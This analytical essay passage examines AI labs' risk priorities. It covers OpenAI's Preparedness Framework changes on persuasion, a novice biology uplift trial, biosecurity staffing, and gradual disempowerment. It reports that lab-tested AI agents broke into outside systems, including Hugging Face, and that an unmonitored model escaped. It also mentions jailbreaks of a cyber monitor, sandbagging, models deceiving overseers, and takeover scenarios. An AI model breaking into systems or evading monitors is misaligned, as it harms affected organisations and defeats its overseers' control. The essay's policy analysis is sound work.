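Misuse was only part of the reason for the delays, because OpenAI also wanted protection against Astra acting without permission. That danger was already real. In 2026, AI agents that laboratories were testing broke into outside organisations' computer systems, although no laboratory had fully automated its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives one such break-in, at the AI platform Hugging Face, and Astra's possible cyber abilities as the two main reasons for stronger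 safeguards. It adds that rapid progress in the company's internal research made the work more urgent.

In this case, concerns about faster AI research and about cyberattacks pushed the company in the same direction. But OpenAI's cyber safeguards include isolating a model during training to contain a runaway agent, as well as refusing to write attack code for criminals. Counting all of them as work on misuse would overstate how much effort went into stopping human attackers.

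### A laboratory trial with novices

Companies rely heavily on written tests to judge biological danger, such as asking a model to find the error in a laboratory procedure. High scores don't prove that a beginner with a chatbot could do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether beginners could, using a randomised trial.

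The trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and an introduction to AI models, but nobody taught them the biology. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

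The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. Growing cells had the highest success rate of the three tasks. 68.8% of people with AI succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

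Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%.

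The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. The researchers planned it expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but fairly good evidence that it did not turn most beginners into competent virologists.

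Participants had access to Claude Opus 4 without its safety classifiers, shortly after Anthropic had activated ASL-3 for that model. This suggests that Anthropic acted before its models could reliably take a novice through such work, which makes it hard to argue that the company neglected the risk. The precaution may still have been necessary, because even a 2.6-fold increase in success, at the upper end of the interval, could matter a great deal if many people tried. OpenAI had also prepared for the possibility that its models would help experts, whom the trial did not include.

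The trial also used models that were available in mid-2025 and are now old. They often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate and note that newer, specialised biology models make fewer such errors. A company deciding how to release a model in late 2026 would need a new trial.

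The trial is slight evidence that the two kinds of work were not strictly divided. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, and one author also worked at METR, which measured how quickly Anthropic was improving its models.

### Who builds defences for everyone else?

Critics have a stronger case about the defence of society as a whole than about company safeguards. A classifier on Claude doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who uses another model, especially one whose weights anybody can download and alter. OpenAI accepted much of this in February 2026. It expected powerful cyber abilities to spread rapidly, and wrote that helping defenders would become "centrally important" in the medium term, although such work was still "nascent". It offered its security agent, Aardvark, free to some open-source software projects.

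In biology, the equivalent defences are mostly physical: systems that detect a new pathogen early, stockpiles of protective equipment, and ways of cleaning the air. AI companies don't normally provide these, and better chatbot filters can't replace them.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, has argued that a number of generalists should probably move from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. She uses "generalists" to mean people who are good at running organisations, writing, analysis and getting things done. She thinks biosecurity is much more neglected than AI and offers more straightforward projects, although she puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at roughly 20 to 30% from AI and 1 to 3% from biology. She says she relies partly on a colleague for the biology figure.

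Her argument is about marginal value, the good that one more person would do. At the midpoints of her ranges, AI is about 12.5 times as dangerous as biology. If the only aim is to reduce existential risk, one more person does more good in biosecurity if the share of biological risk they could remove is more than 12.5 times the share of AI risk they could remove. That is possible if AI safety already has many generalists and biosecurity has few, but Cotra did not estimate how much one more person would reduce either risk.

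One reader objected that comparing two probabilities of catastrophe leaves out other reasons to work on AI, such as preventing seizures of power or making a good future better. Cotra replied that these might be good reasons for the people they motivate, but that most generalists in the field were working on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, which she considered fairly comparable to biosecurity. Her estimate of the probability of a biological catastrophe includes people using AI to make a biological weapon, but excludes a hostile AI using one to take over. Biological defences would also help against such an AI, so her comparison may slightly understate their value.

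The philosopher Tyler John has made a similar but more alarmed appeal. He believes that AI models can already, or will soon, give accurate instructions for every step of a biological attack, and that users can easily get around their safeguards. He also says that freely downloadable models are only a few months behind the best ones, and that anyone can remove their protections within minutes for less than $50. He therefore expects limits on access to fail, and thinks testing models is useful mainly for frightening politicians.

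John probably overstates how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, since OpenAI's testers needed well over a thousand hours to find six complete jailbreaks for a single cyber monitor. His point about downloadable models is stronger. He also argues that a biology undergraduate with unlimited scientific knowledge could do the practical work. The trial's participants mostly could not, but the models they used often gave them wrong information, so he could still be right about a model that makes fewer mistakes.

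John points to a plan by the biologist Kevin Esvelt called "Delay, Detect, Defend". Delay means using rules and access controls to make attacks harder. Detect means monitoring genetic material for signs of a dangerous new pathogen. Defend means equipping essential workers, keeping food and other supplies moving, and using measures such as far-ultraviolet light to slow the spread of disease. John thinks delay has largely failed and detection has gone fairly well, so most of the urgent work is now in defence. He says money is available, and the main shortage is of people who can take on a large project and run it themselves.

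Secrecy may explain part of that shortage. Biosecurity specialists worry about information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm, so they avoid describing the worst threats in public. One reader argued in reply to John that this secrecy has left few good routes into the field and made the risk of extinction from biology seem less convincing than the risk from AI. John agreed that secrecy had held back recruitment, but thought that money, the excitement of AI and other social effects probably mattered more. He added that AI work carries higher status and is better for a career.

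Only one of these explanations describes crowding out, in the sense of one field losing staff to another. John suspects that too many people who work on global catastrophes have moved into AI alignment, but he gave no numbers, and alignment is much broader than work on automated AI research. Secrecy would keep biosecurity small even if nobody had worried about automated AI research, and pay and prestige draw people to the whole AI industry, including jobs unrelated to safety.

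John wanted the next three to five capable, entrepreneurial people who were undecided between AI safety and biosecurity to choose biosecurity, and he said they would not need a background in biology. AI safety could spare that many people without changing its priorities, so someone can agree with his request and still think that automated AI research deserves most of the attention it receives.

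## Which risks do company safety frameworks track, and why did persuasion drop out of one?

OpenAI's April 2025 framework dropped persuasion and promoted self-improvement, which gives critics about as good an example of crowding out as they could find in company policy. But OpenAI justified the change with general tests that most slow or scattered harms fail, and those tests could have removed persuasion even if nobody at the company had worried about automated research.

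### What OpenAI changed

The revision treated each of the four categories from 2023 differently.

| Category in 2023 | Place in the April 2025 version |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biological and chemical threats tracked; nuclear and radiological threats moved to research |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and autonomous replication moved to research |
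| Persuasion | Removed from the framework |

When OpenAI tracks a category, it commits to measuring models' abilities in that category before each major release and to preparing safeguards in advance. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

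OpenAI makes a weaker commitment for research categories, promising to study how the harm might happen, develop better tests, and publish summaries where it can. Besides the three areas in the table, these categories cover sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on tests) and the ability to undermine safeguards.

Persuasion did not become a research category either. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would handle it in other ways, including the Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations (organised attempts to manipulate public opinion). OpenAI also pointed to its work on C2PA, a standard for recording where an image or video came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject.

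These measures can all reduce harm, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to hold back a model.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent OpenAI models had already reached "medium" for persuasion. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place, so a rating one level higher could have blocked a release. Removing the persuasion category therefore removed a possible obstacle to OpenAI's business. There is no direct evidence that this was the motive, but the timing fits it as well as it fits the two rival explanations.

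### The five tests

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it poses passes all five of the company's tests. The third test depends on OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI wrote that its other safety work also covers smaller harms.

The framework does not include a separate assessment of persuasion on each test. The last column below shows how the tests would probably apply to a mass influence campaign run with AI.

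| Test | What OpenAI requires | An AI influence campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm | Could pass, for example if the campaign set off mass violence |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Passes in part: experiments can measure changed opinions, but not the violence that might follow |
| Severe | The harm would meet the definition above | Fails in most cases |
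| Net new | Nobody could have caused the harm with the tools of about 2021, at that scale or cost, or with that kind of attacker | Could pass on scale and cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The severe harm is felt at once, or is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it | Fails in most cases, because opinions shift gradually and people can respond |

OpenAI mainly cited severity to explain why it dropped persuasion. It wrote that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

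Harms spread thinly over many people can fail the severity test even when the total is large. If AI-written scams cost ten million people $1,000 each, the total would be $10 billion, far below the test's threshold of hundreds of billions.

The definition also leaves out harms other than deaths, injuries and financial losses. If a small group used AI to seize a government without bloodshed, the harm would be sudden and perhaps permanent, so it could pass the fifth test. But it might fail the third, because the definition doesn't count the loss of political freedom.

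Gradual disempowerment has the same problem and is harder to measure before a model's release. It could pass the fifth test only if it counted as "irremediable", meaning that people who had lost their influence could not win it back.

The tests have a sensible purpose, since a company should delay a release when doing so prevents irreversible harm. A pathogen spreads before anyone can pass a law, whereas voters, journalists and courts have some time to respond to propaganda. But this reasoning assumes that those institutions will respond, and if they don't, nobody has planned for the harm.

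### How persuasive are the models?

OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework before the best evidence on that risk appeared. The largest study from 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, measured how far people's opinions moved in three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK. Most of them discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models. The conversations covered 707 issues, and the researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

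Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more so. Both had a greater effect than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model. The most persuasive methods worked by filling the conversation with factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate.

These results weaken the idea that persuasion is too vague to test. They also make a test at release less informative, because further training (fine-tuning) can make the model considerably more persuasive. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Under the April 2025 text, a fine-tuned version of a model that had not reached "High" ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant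 rise in ability. Because the framework no longer tracks persuasion, a rise in persuasiveness alone would not count as such a rise.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint again by Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

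The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changed survey answers, because donating means giving up money. The comparison with professionals bears on OpenAI's fourth test. In 2021, a campaign that wanted skilled persuaders had to hire and train them, and each could talk to only one household at a time. If software persuades people better at a small fraction of the price, then persuasion at that scale and cost is new.

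Neither study shows that persuasion meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read the arguments, but voters can ignore them or also hear from the other side's AI. The evidence has made it harder to exclude persuasion on the grounds that it is an old risk or can't be measured, so the case for leaving it out now depends mostly on how severe the harm would be and whether society could repair it.

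### Did self-improvement push persuasion out?

Faster AI research does not injure anyone by itself, but OpenAI argues for tracking it because a rapid, hard-to-follow rise in AI ability could produce new dangers faster than the company could identify and control them. OpenAI called this a distinct risk that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable.

The thresholds also describe speed instead of damage. A model reaches "High" when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the advance from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace.

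So OpenAI accepted an indirect route to severe harm for self-improvement but apparently not for persuasion. An influence campaign could also lead to severe harm indirectly, by starting a conflict or destroying trust in a government during an emergency. OpenAI could reply that self-improvement would worsen all the other risks at once, and that a company that lost control of the process might be unable to correct the mistake. This distinction is reasonable but depends on a particular view of how fast and how far AI would improve. To this extent, concern about automated research did shape the list.

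It is much less likely that self-improvement took persuasion's place. The framework doesn't limit the number of categories, so OpenAI could have tracked both. OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear weapons, because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get. It moved autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, to the research list too, which it would be unlikely to do if it were making room for the risk of runaway AI.

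The origin of the tests is further evidence. OpenAI credited Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, as one of its sources for them. That framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not persuasion or automated research. Meta had therefore used similar tests and left out persuasion, even though it was not tracking automated research.

OpenAI's framework still covers persuasion by a model acting on its own. The research category for long-range autonomy includes a model that tricks people as part of an attack nobody directed, and the category for undermining safeguards includes a model that deceives its overseers. Neither category covers a political party or foreign government that uses an obedient model to manipulate millions of people. This is a small example of people considering a risk only as part of runaway AI scenarios.

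Critics saw the revision as a general retreat. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas, and warned readers not to rely on the company's list of changes because it was incomplete. He acknowledged that some of his complaints also applied to other AI companies. Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was glad it had updated the document. Other specialists quoted by Fortune praised the framework's clearer categories and its attention to models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards.

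### What other companies track

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 as a "critical capability level", its term for an ability dangerous enough to require special protection. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The same update sharpened the framework's definitions to focus on the most critical threats (Google DeepMind, 2025), so the company was also selecting for severity when it added manipulation. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, called a tracked capability level, in some areas.

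Anthropic concentrates on fewer risks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, now in its third version, is "not designed to be comprehensive" and focuses on the company's highest-priority catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic deals with persuasion through its rules for users. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, an update that took effect in November 2026 gathered the company's restrictions on deceptive campaigns into one section, which covers fake accounts and tools for running influence operations.

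The table compares the main frameworks. The rows for Meta and xAI describe the versions that those companies published in 2025.

| Company | Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | Persuasion | Automated research | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological, chemical, cyber | Handled outside the framework | Tracked category | No category |
| Anthropic | Biological, chemical | Handled through rules for users | Threshold | No separate threshold |
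| Google DeepMind | Biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear, cyber | Critical capability level | Critical capability levels | No separate level |
| Meta | Biological, chemical, cyber | No category | No category | No category |
| xAI | Biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear, cyber | No category | No separate category, but covers loss of control | No category |

Comparing the five companies gives little support to the idea that attention to automated research generally displaced persuasion. If it had, the companies that track automated research should be the ones that don't track persuasion. OpenAI and Anthropic fit that pattern, but Google DeepMind tracks both, and Meta and xAI tracked neither. Five companies are too few for a firm conclusion, particularly as they borrow from one another. All five frameworks cover weapons misuse, and none has a separate threshold for power concentration.

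A safety framework mainly shows which risks a company has agreed in advance to treat as reasons for stopping or delaying a model. It doesn't prove how much the company does about any risk, listed or not.

### How manipulation came back

In May 2026, thirteen months after removing persuasion, OpenAI again included manipulation in an official list of risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, including election interference. The framework describes how the company meets new legal duties in California and the European Union. The EU's code of practice for AI companies names harmful manipulation as a risk.

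The threshold for severe harm is also far lower than in the Preparedness Framework. It includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Widely scattered harms may still not qualify, because millions of separate conversations are not obviously one incident.

OpenAI set out three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier can do. It gave no tiers for manipulation. It called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because this area of systemic risk was so new, and wrote that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk.

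That explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's history. The company made persuasion one of its four categories in December 2023 and rated models on it. If the old ratings were poor, OpenAI had more than two years to improve them. Making persuasion a research category in 2025 would have committed the company to doing so.

OpenAI also argued, more convincingly, that monitoring a model after release often works better against influence operations than testing it beforehand. A laboratory test can show that a model writes convincing arguments, but not that someone is using it to run thousands of fake accounts. However, OpenAI uses both testing and monitoring against biological and cyber misuse, where the danger also depends on what users do. Monitoring, like the filters against biological misuse, would also miss anyone who uses another company's model.

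Anthropic also separates its own priorities from its legal duties, leaving any further regulatory requirements to documents outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a criticism by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic's compliance framework was weaker than its main policy and had no binding provisions on internal deployment (the use of models inside the company).

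OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but manipulation appears only in the legal document. The law put the subject back on a list, but OpenAI still has no set level of manipulative ability that would count as too dangerous.

### The rewrite after August 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its rules again, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and the company found that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. The existing framework's general approach dates from 2023, but its five tests and current list of categories date from April 2025, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated back to 2023.

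The planned changes concerned control over the models themselves. OpenAI wanted the framework to bring together monitoring, security and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). Its new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every step for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated that the system needs roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what it could do.

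This is a large, measurable expense on stopping models from acting without permission. It does not directly address users who ask for propaganda from a model that follows instructions. But a real break-in prompted the spending, so it is poor evidence that the money was being spent because of a theory about future self-improvement.

OpenAI's staffing seemed to follow the three tracked categories. In August, the Financial Times reported that the company had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical abilities, and self-improvement. The statement is not a full staff list, and people elsewhere in OpenAI investigate influence operations,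 but it suggests that tracking a risk can lead the company to put a senior person in charge of it.

OpenAI still used the old thresholds when it assessed Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new procedures around those thresholds. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

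The most relevant change for persuasion was in the Model Spec, where OpenAI had moved part of its handling of the risk in 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Spec to make human agency one of five core values and to direct models to help users make their own decisions. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI admitted its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. The Spec describes how a model should behave, which is weaker protection than a test the model must pass, especially when OpenAI accepts that its models fall short.

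At the end of November, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before their models passed successive levels of general ability. One measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. At the first level, the priority would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

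Such limits could slow the growth of every dangerous ability, including persuasion, without anyone having to decide which risk deserves a category. But OpenAI would still need the kind of test it stopped requiring in 2025 to find out whether a model below the limit was already good enough at manipulation to do serious harm.

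## Does planning for a sudden takeover miss gradual disempowerment?

Capability thresholds and release reviews are based on the assumption that danger arrives with a particular model, so a company can catch it by testing each model well enough. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

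*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025, three months before *AI 2027*. Its six authors include the computer scientists David Krueger and David Duvenaud, and Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus. The paper describes companies, governments and ordinary people handing more and more work to AI because it is cheaper or better. People as a whole could lose influence this way even if no AI system plots against anyone and each one does exactly what its owner asks.

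### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states today mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and thought to function. A government that recruits its soldiers from the population, for example, can't treat that population too badly. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit control matters more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

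AI could remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work, workers will have few other tasks to move to. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that don't, and states would face similar pressure from military rivals. The change can also begin before the technology is ready. A student who expects AI to take over translation has less reason to train as a translator, which leaves fewer translators and makes replacement more likely.

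People are now both the buyers and the sellers in most transactions. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. If wages disappear, most people lose the money they use to influence what gets produced.

In human culture, an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them, which limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. AI systems that write, spread and respond to ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

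Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions. Economic statistics could look excellent throughout. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could end in human extinction.

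### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

To see how the argument applies to a government, suppose a state collects 100 a year, with 80 from taxes on workers' wages and purchases and 20 from taxes on company profits. A strike that stops a fifth of all work costs it 16% of its revenue, even if profits don't fall. AI then replaces most workers, and revenue doubles to 200, with 190 from profits and 10 from workers. A strike by a fifth of the remaining workers now costs the state 2, or 1% of its revenue.

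The government also gains less from good schools, because educated workers no longer bring in much tax. Voters may still demand schools, but other checks on the state weaken at the same time. With automated weapons and surveillance, the state relies on fewer police officers and soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, they may become too complex for citizens to follow without AI.

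Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue, but they warn that using such a tax to pay everyone an income would shift the burden from one institution to another. People would depend more on the state just as the state came to depend less on them. A government that regulated AI-made media to protect culture would also gain power over what citizens hear. Companies enriched by automation could lobby against both measures, as tobacco companies lobbied against smoking controls for decades.

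The main real-world evidence comes from rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their citizens' work. Their rulers can use this money to keep elites and the army loyal, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to AI and concludes that legislators should tax AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The paper also claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which seems inconsistent with average incomes there. The Gulf states are better examples of relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens live well but have little say in government.

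Norway is a counterexample because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive a large income that doesn't come from wages. But Norway still needs workers, soldiers and officials, so it doesn't show what would happen to a state that needed none of them.

### Is anyone avoiding the subject?

Gradual disempowerment could be a real danger without being neglected, if specialists already put as much effort into it as they usefully can.

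Kulveit and colleagues say that most work on existential risk from AI has concerned either deliberate misuse or an abrupt takeover by AI systems with goals of their own. Their criticism is about takeover scenarios in general, and it applies to automated AI research mainly because an intelligence explosion is a common explanation of how an AI system could quickly become powerful enough to take over.

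The pace of research also matters for gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If automated research brings capable systems sooner, firms and states can replace people sooner. Work on slowing or monitoring that research would therefore give people more time to deal with gradual disempowerment, but it wouldn't settle how to tax AI profits or who should control an automated army.

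Jan Kulveit made a more pointed complaint in a 2025 blog post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He described specialists who avoid the problem by passing it to another field, which he compared to a shell game. An economist might trust the state to redistribute income, while a political scientist might trust a healthy public culture to restrain the state. Each answer relies on an institution that, according to the argument, AI is also weakening. Kulveit used "flinch" to describe starting to consider the problem and then turning back to a familiar risk, such as a hostile AI seizing power.

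This is one participant's account of his colleagues' reasoning, and he has a stake in the argument they resisted. Some may have returned to takeover because they had considered both dangers and found takeover more likely. A fairer test would ask specialists to assume no takeover happens, then explain which institution would keep serving people and why. If most of them kept pointing to one another's fields for the answer, Kulveit's complaint would be much stronger. That would still only show a gap in their thinking, and a separate study would be needed to show that interest in automated research caused it.

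### Tom Davidson's objections

Davidson, who argues that automated AI research makes other risks worse, spent a couple of days on the paper and published rough notes. He liked its point about culture and its attention to competition, but he doubted that gradual disempowerment was an important risk in its own right.

Davidson first argued that people may stop earning wages, but some of them will still own companies and other assets, so the income that AI produces will go to them. If AI systems somehow earned money themselves, governments could tax it. On this view, most people could lose their economic power to a small number of other people. Davidson could not see how the leaders of the US and China and the heads of the main AI companies would lose control as well, as long as their AI systems told them the truth. Another reader asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by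 pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods.

The authors reply that ownership does not guarantee power. Their paper cites the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite a strong starting position. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud added the example of kings, who began with absolute authority and ended as figureheads. One author also expected AI systems to gain legal rights, and thought their lack of rights would be the first of several safeguards to fail. If AI systems could own property, they could keep their profits.

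These historical examples fit Davidson's view better than the paper's, because aristocrats and kings lost power to other people. The paper does not explain convincingly how everyone, including those in charge, would lose influence to AI systems that do as they are told. For most people, though, the distinction would matter little, because someone with no income and no effective vote is in much the same position whether AI systems or a few hundred owners make the decisions. Davidson accepts that this slow route to concentrated power differs from an AI-enabled coup, because nobody has to plan it.

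He also questioned whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He argued that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that an AI system that really served their interests might govern better than they do, and that refusing its help could be a grave mistake. The two sides are closer on this point than they seem, since Kulveit and colleagues also suggest giving people AI delegates to represent them faithfully.

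It is hard to know what faithful representation means. One participant in the debate pointed out that people's values conflict, and that a system that tries to resolve the conflicts could end up almost anywhere. For example, someone may want to be flattered today and well informed next year. An AI system that flatters them has followed instructions and still done harm. Davidson's objection therefore works best where people can check the results and take the decision back.

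Davidson's most practical objection is that a slow problem gives people years to study what is going wrong, with the help of much better AI. An AI takeover or a coup may be too late to stop by the time it becomes visible, so people have to prepare for it in advance. He concluded that most work on gradual disempowerment could wait.

Waiting is sensible for detailed economic policy, because nobody yet knows which jobs AI will take or how fast. But that uncertainty is a poor reason to delay measures that depend on citizens' bargaining power. In the invented state, workers could force through a new tax law far more easily while a strike still cost the government 16% of its revenue. Measurement also needs to start early, or later researchers will struggle to tell how far things have changed. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI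 makes, and how much widely read or watched material comes mainly from people.

Davidson also argued that the scenario requires AI systems to stay slightly misaligned for a long time, which he doubted would happen. Companies could assign millions of AI systems to research a fix for the misalignment. Those systems would either help or sabotage the work, and sabotage would be the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. He guessed that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

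Davidson then tried to write the best case for the other side and found it more persuasive than he had expected. In his version, around 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller sellers compete for customers who prefer AI that flatters them. People adopt beliefs that justify giving AI a growing share of resources, and they treat warnings as personal attacks. Rival governments can't agree to stop because neither will let the other inspect its systems. Davidson called this a coherent threat, though less worrying than takeover or a coup. The scenario also weakens his case for waiting, because the people in it have plenty of time and still do not act.

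Another reader put the chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or the loss of democracy at around 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at 10% after countermeasures. Much of the apparently sharp disagreement with Davidson may arise because the reader grouped power concentration with gradual disempowerment, while Davidson kept them apart. Neither offered data for his figures.

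One of the paper's authors replied that gradual disempowerment interested him partly because it makes a takeover more likely, much as a race between AI companies does. He admitted that the paper had not explained this connection well. A plausible explanation is that if AI already ran the army and advised every minister, a hostile AI would have less left to seize and fewer people could resist it. This is a good reason to study the slow process, even for people who worry only about takeover. But he also concedes part of Davidson's point, since the final catastrophe would then come from a takeover.

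### What followed in 2025 and 2026

A small research community quickly formed around the subject. The International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field, accepted a version of the argument as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (August 2025) treated gradual loss of control as a separate pathway, in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to live. It concluded that much of the protection would have to come from how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Company safety frameworks, which set conditions for releasing models, can do little about either. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposed short-sighted policymaking as another possible cause.

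Researchers also organised three workshops in less than a year. Duvenaud and his colleagues held the first on 14 July 2025, with support from a University of Toronto institute where he holds an endowed professorship, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. *Summary of our workshop on Post-AGI outcomes* lists a talk by the political scientist Morgan MacInnes on how new technology has eroded people's welfare in the past, and another by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether good values can compete with a drive to replicate as fast as possible.

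The second workshop was held alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in San Diego that December. Its programme, in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, included Turan speaking on concrete ways people might slowly lose control. The organisers planned the third workshop for May 2026 in Berkeley. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* made political economy a main theme and included the question of how political systems could adapt once they no longer need people.

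These workshops brought in economists and political scientists, as the original paper had recommended. But two of its authors were among the organisers and speakers, so the workshops are weaker evidence of outside interest than their number suggests. A large funding call devoted to gradual disempowerment would be better evidence, but no prominent one has emerged.

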